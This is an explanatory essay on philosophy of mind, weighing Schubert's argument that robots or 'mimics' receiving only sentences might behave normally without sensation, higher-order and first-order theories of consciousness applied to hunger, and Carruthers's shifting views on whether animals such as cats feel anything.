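- Alice is blind. Her glasses murmur descriptions of whatever is in front of her, so she can ask a friend about her new hairdo.
- Charlene feels touch but was born unable to feel pain. Her suit detects injuries and tells her through earbuds where they are and how bad. She says "Ow, my leg!" because it is a quick way to alert other people.

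A mimic for hunger would be someone who never feels hungry and wears a blood monitor that displays "You need food". The display does much the same job as Holds(Hungry, s). Schubert's argument, set out in steps, is this:

1. A mimic gets the information from one sense only in the form of sentences.
2. The mimic still behaves like someone who has that sense.
3. The mimic has none of that sense's sensations.
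4. Normal behaviour therefore doesn't show that the sensations are present.
5. Bob and his glasses together receive the same sounds as a hearing person and extract the same facts, so a lack of input or of facts can't explain why he has no sensations of sound.
6. Implanting the sound processor in Bob's brain wouldn't give him those sensations, so its location can't explain this either.
7. What Bob lacks is a representation in working memory that ties the facts to the stream of sound they came from. Sensation depends on such a representation.
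8. A robot could get nothing but sentences from all its senses, behave normally and feel nothing.

For line 7, Schubert compares Bob with someone who sees a mug. The mug appears to the viewer as a coloured surface in space. The viewer knows of each visible point that it belongs to the mug, and can inspect any part of the mug. Someone given only the word "mug" has no such surface to inspect.

Line 2 is true of conversation but not of everything people do. Schubert admits in a footnote that Alice would also rely on touch and on her sense of where her limbs are to get around. Grasping things would be harder, and she might need beeps to guide her hand. Beeps that change with distance are sensory signals rather than sentences. Bob's mimicry is also limited, because if someone who knew about his deafness asked whether he really experienced sounds, he would probably admit that he didn't. So the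 mimics show that everyday talk about sights and sounds is poor evidence of sensation, but they don't rule out that some behaviour could be good evidence.

Experiments with blind people complicate line 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes a device that turns a camera's images into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first, users feel only tickling. After practice, as long as they control the camera themselves, it seems to them that there are objects in space, such as a ball coming towards them. An artificial sense can change what its user experiences. But these users receive detailed patterns rather than sentences, which fits Schubert's explanation quite well.

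Line 7 is the weakest step, because Bob differs from a hearing person in other ways. For instance, he is never in a state of hearing, so he can't be aware of being in one, and some philosophers think a state is conscious because the person is aware of being in it. The example doesn't show whether their explanation or Schubert's is correct. Schubert also doesn't claim that his condition is sufficient. He thinks a robot whose representation of damage met the condition might feel pain, but "we still could not confidently predict this".

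The condition also seems too easy to meet for simple bodily feelings. Schubert suggests that a headache might need only six locations in the head, with a degree of severity for each. Hunger may be about as simple. A robot that keeps its current battery reading in working memory and labels it "low battery" has a very small version of the same structure. Few people would conclude that the robot feels its battery running down.

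Line 8 goes beyond the human examples. Bob reads his sentences and Alice hears hers, so nobody could be a mimic in every sense at once and still receive the sentences. Schubert supports the line by claiming that a fast enough processor could combine sentences from several senses and use them to control a robot. He thinks such a robot could have *objective self-awareness*, meaning that it could describe itself accurately, as Google's Gemini already can. He also thinks language models without physical perception have objective self-awareness but no sensations, though he allows that someone might count objective self-awareness itself as a minimal kind of experience.

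Schubert concludes that if robots could suffer, society would have to protect them from suffering. He suggests designing robots to avoid cuts and extreme heat without the kind of representation that might produce pain. But he thinks a machine with highly developed human-like abilities would probably deserve respect even if it could not suffer.

### Hunger and the thought of being hungry

According to *first-order theories* of consciousness, such as those of Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, a state is felt if it represents the world or the body in fine detail and is available to the processes that guide thought and action. Hunger comes in more degrees than we have words for, and it influences what we think about and do, so on these theories it is felt. A person or animal doesn't also have to represent the hunger as a state of mind, so a cat could feel hungry without having any thought about itself.

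*Higher-order theories* start from mental states that people are in without noticing. A driver lost in thought can steer round obstacles for miles and remember none of them, though the driver must have seen them to avoid a crash. People with *blindsight*, caused by damage to the brain's primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but reach for objects there with at least 80 per cent of normal accuracy. A patient known as D.F., with different brain damage, could only guess which way a slot was turned but posted letters through it almost normally. Higher-order theorists think these people lack awareness of their own seeing. According to *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, all such theories hold that nobody has a conscious mental state without some awareness of having it.

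In David Rosenthal's version, a state is conscious when it causes the thought "I am in this state" without any conscious inference. Suppose a woman absorbed in her work snaps at a colleague because she is hungry. If she infers from this that she must be hungry, she knows about her hunger but doesn't thereby feel it. She feels it when the hunger itself makes her think that she is hungry. This thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need another thought about it, and so on forever.

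If Rosenthal is right, feeling hungry requires representing one's own mind. "I am hungry" has to mean that I am in a certain mental state, not just that my body needs food. Holds(LowBattery, s₁) doesn't meet this condition, because it describes a battery.

Critics ask why a thought about an unfelt state should make that state felt, since thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. Defenders reply that a rock can't become conscious because it isn't a mental state. A thought about a state that doesn't exist is harder to explain. Rosenthal cites dental patients who thought the drill was hurting them although the relevant nerves were dead. Fear, noise and vibration had misled them. He counts this as conscious pain. Ned Block objects that merely thinking one is in pain shouldn't be awful in the way pain is. Fear may instead have produced a real pain that the patients then noticed, in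 which case the thought alone didn't produce the conscious pain.

The division between the two kinds of theory is disputed. Gottlieb (2017), in *The collapse argument*, argues that many first-order theories become higher-order ones once someone spells them out, for example by explaining what it means for a state to be "available". Pérez, in *Why Should Our Mind-Reading Abilities Be Involved in the Explanation of Phenomenal Consciousness*, defends first-order theories and argues that either the disagreement is only about words or higher-order theorists misunderstand what needs explaining.

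### Does that thought need a logic of knowledge?

A robot could have the kind of thought Rosenthal requires without an extension of logic. If HungerState is a term for one of the robot's internal states, the robot can store In(I, HungerState, s₁), an ordinary first-order sentence relating the robot to that state. The robot doesn't need quotation, concepts or an operator to have this thought, though an engineer would need one of them to report that the robot *thinks* it, because "thinks that" is opaque.

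The operator K would fit poorly anyway. Kp implies that p is true, whereas Rosenthal allows people to think they are in pain when they aren't in that state. Positive introspection also adds endless levels of knowing that one knows, but Rosenthal needs only one further thought for an ordinary feeling.

Some higher-order theories don't need a sentence. John Locke and, more recently, David Armstrong proposed an *inner sense* that perceives our mental states, unlike the nerves that carry signals from the stomach. Robert Van Gulick thinks that the way a mental state affects other states and behaviour can implicitly represent that state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any animal's drinking would then implicitly represent its thirst. Van Gulick needs a stricter notion of implicit representation, or every mental state of every creature will count as conscious.

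Storing In(I, HungerState, s₁) might not make the robot feel hungry. Rosenthal requires the hunger state itself to be a mental state with the right kind of content, and a number in a register may not qualify. Critics of higher-order theories say they can conceive of a creature that has all the required representations but no feelings. Defenders reply that a good explanation of consciousness doesn't have to make such a creature inconceivable.

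### Carruthers and the hungry cat

If felt hunger requires a thought about one's own mind, a hungry cat may feel nothing. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepted this conclusion for many years. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), he argues as follows:

1. Some form of higher-order thought theory gives the best account of what makes a mental state conscious.
2. Cats, dogs, sheep and pigs can't have thoughts about their own mental states.
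3. They therefore have no conscious mental states.

He noted that researchers disagreed about chimpanzees and other apes. The argument also threatens to exclude human infants. Many people are more certain that cats and babies feel things than that any theory of consciousness is true, so they reject line 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* raises the question of how much weight such judgements deserve against the arguments for a theory. Carruthers suggested that when we imagine an animal's experience, our own images are conscious, so we wrongly assume that the animal's experience is conscious too.

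Others reject line 2. Rocco Gennaro first proposed that an animal might think "this is different from that" about two of its experiences. But it is unclear why this thought would be about experiences rather than, say, two colours. Gennaro later relied on behavioural evidence, such as scrub jays that return alone to move food another bird saw them hide. He also appeals to animal metacognition, though a monkey that declines a memory test may only be responding to a weak memory trace. Behdadi (2017) considers Carruthers's case weak by now because it cites just three empirical publications, the latest from 1998.

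Carruthers's moral conclusions changed before he gave up higher-order theories. *Brute Experience* (Carruthers 1989) argued that animals' pains are not conscious. *Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) attributes to him the conclusion that we owe animals no moral consideration, and criticises his premises as undefended. But according to a note in a later reprint of the 1989 paper, he no longer accepts its theory of consciousness, or its claim that unconscious pains can't be proper objects of sympathy. *Why the Question of Animal Consciousness Might Not Matter Very Much* (Carruthers 2005) adds that phenomenal consciousness may have almost no function even in human thought, so its absence wouldn't make animal minds radically different from ours.

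Carruthers's *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017) then defends first-order theories against his own earlier attack. His 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds* supports *global workspace theory*, according to which information is conscious when working memory holds it and makes it available to many mental systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon explains in a review of the book that Carruthers came to think this theory is simpler than his old one and meets all the same requirements.

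Since many animals have something like a workspace, one might expect Carruthers to conclude that they are conscious after all. Instead he concludes that there is no fact of the matter. His argument in The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument* runs roughly like this:

1. We think of felt experience from our own case, as "states like *this*", without any commitment about how such states work.
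2. There are no qualia, so "like this" doesn't pick out a special property that a monkey's states either have or lack.
3. "The monkey has states like this" can therefore only mean that if the monkey had my dispositions to judge what counts as "like this", it would judge that it has such states.
4. A monkey with those dispositions could reflect on its own experiences, so its mind would be very different from a real monkey's.
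5. The comparison therefore doesn't settle anything about real monkeys.

Carruthers compares this to visiting a neighbourhood and exclaiming that it is the sort of place where one should live. Another neighbourhood is of that sort if the same person would say so after seeing it. But a visitor can judge a neighbourhood without changing it, whereas giving a monkey human judgement would alter its mind. The same reasoning applies to infants. In his slides *The problem of animal consciousness* (2018), Carruthers imagines that we know everything about how a chicken, a salmon or a honey bee works, in which case calling it conscious would add only a label.

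A reader of the blog post asked whether the monkey might lack only the *concept* of felt experience, not the experience itself. Carruthers replied that the first-person concept determines what the question means, so we can't ask it without projecting our own dispositions onto the monkey. Simon objects that a word may refer to a natural kind even if our use of the word doesn't single that kind out. "Conscious" might refer to a type of attention network found in many species, in which case there would be a fact about monkeys that we don't know. Barcellos also argues against Carruthers's view in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calling it nihilism.

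Carruthers doesn't think that his new conclusion changes how we should treat animals. Simon reports that he thinks an animal's pains and frustrated desires may matter morally whether or not they are phenomenally conscious, and that it is appropriate to sympathise with an animal because we understand what it wants and needs. On this view, a hungry cat deserves sympathy because it wants food and has none. Carruthers doesn't refute people who think that only felt pleasure and pain matter, but they would have to accept that there is sometimes no fact about whether an animal's pain is bad.
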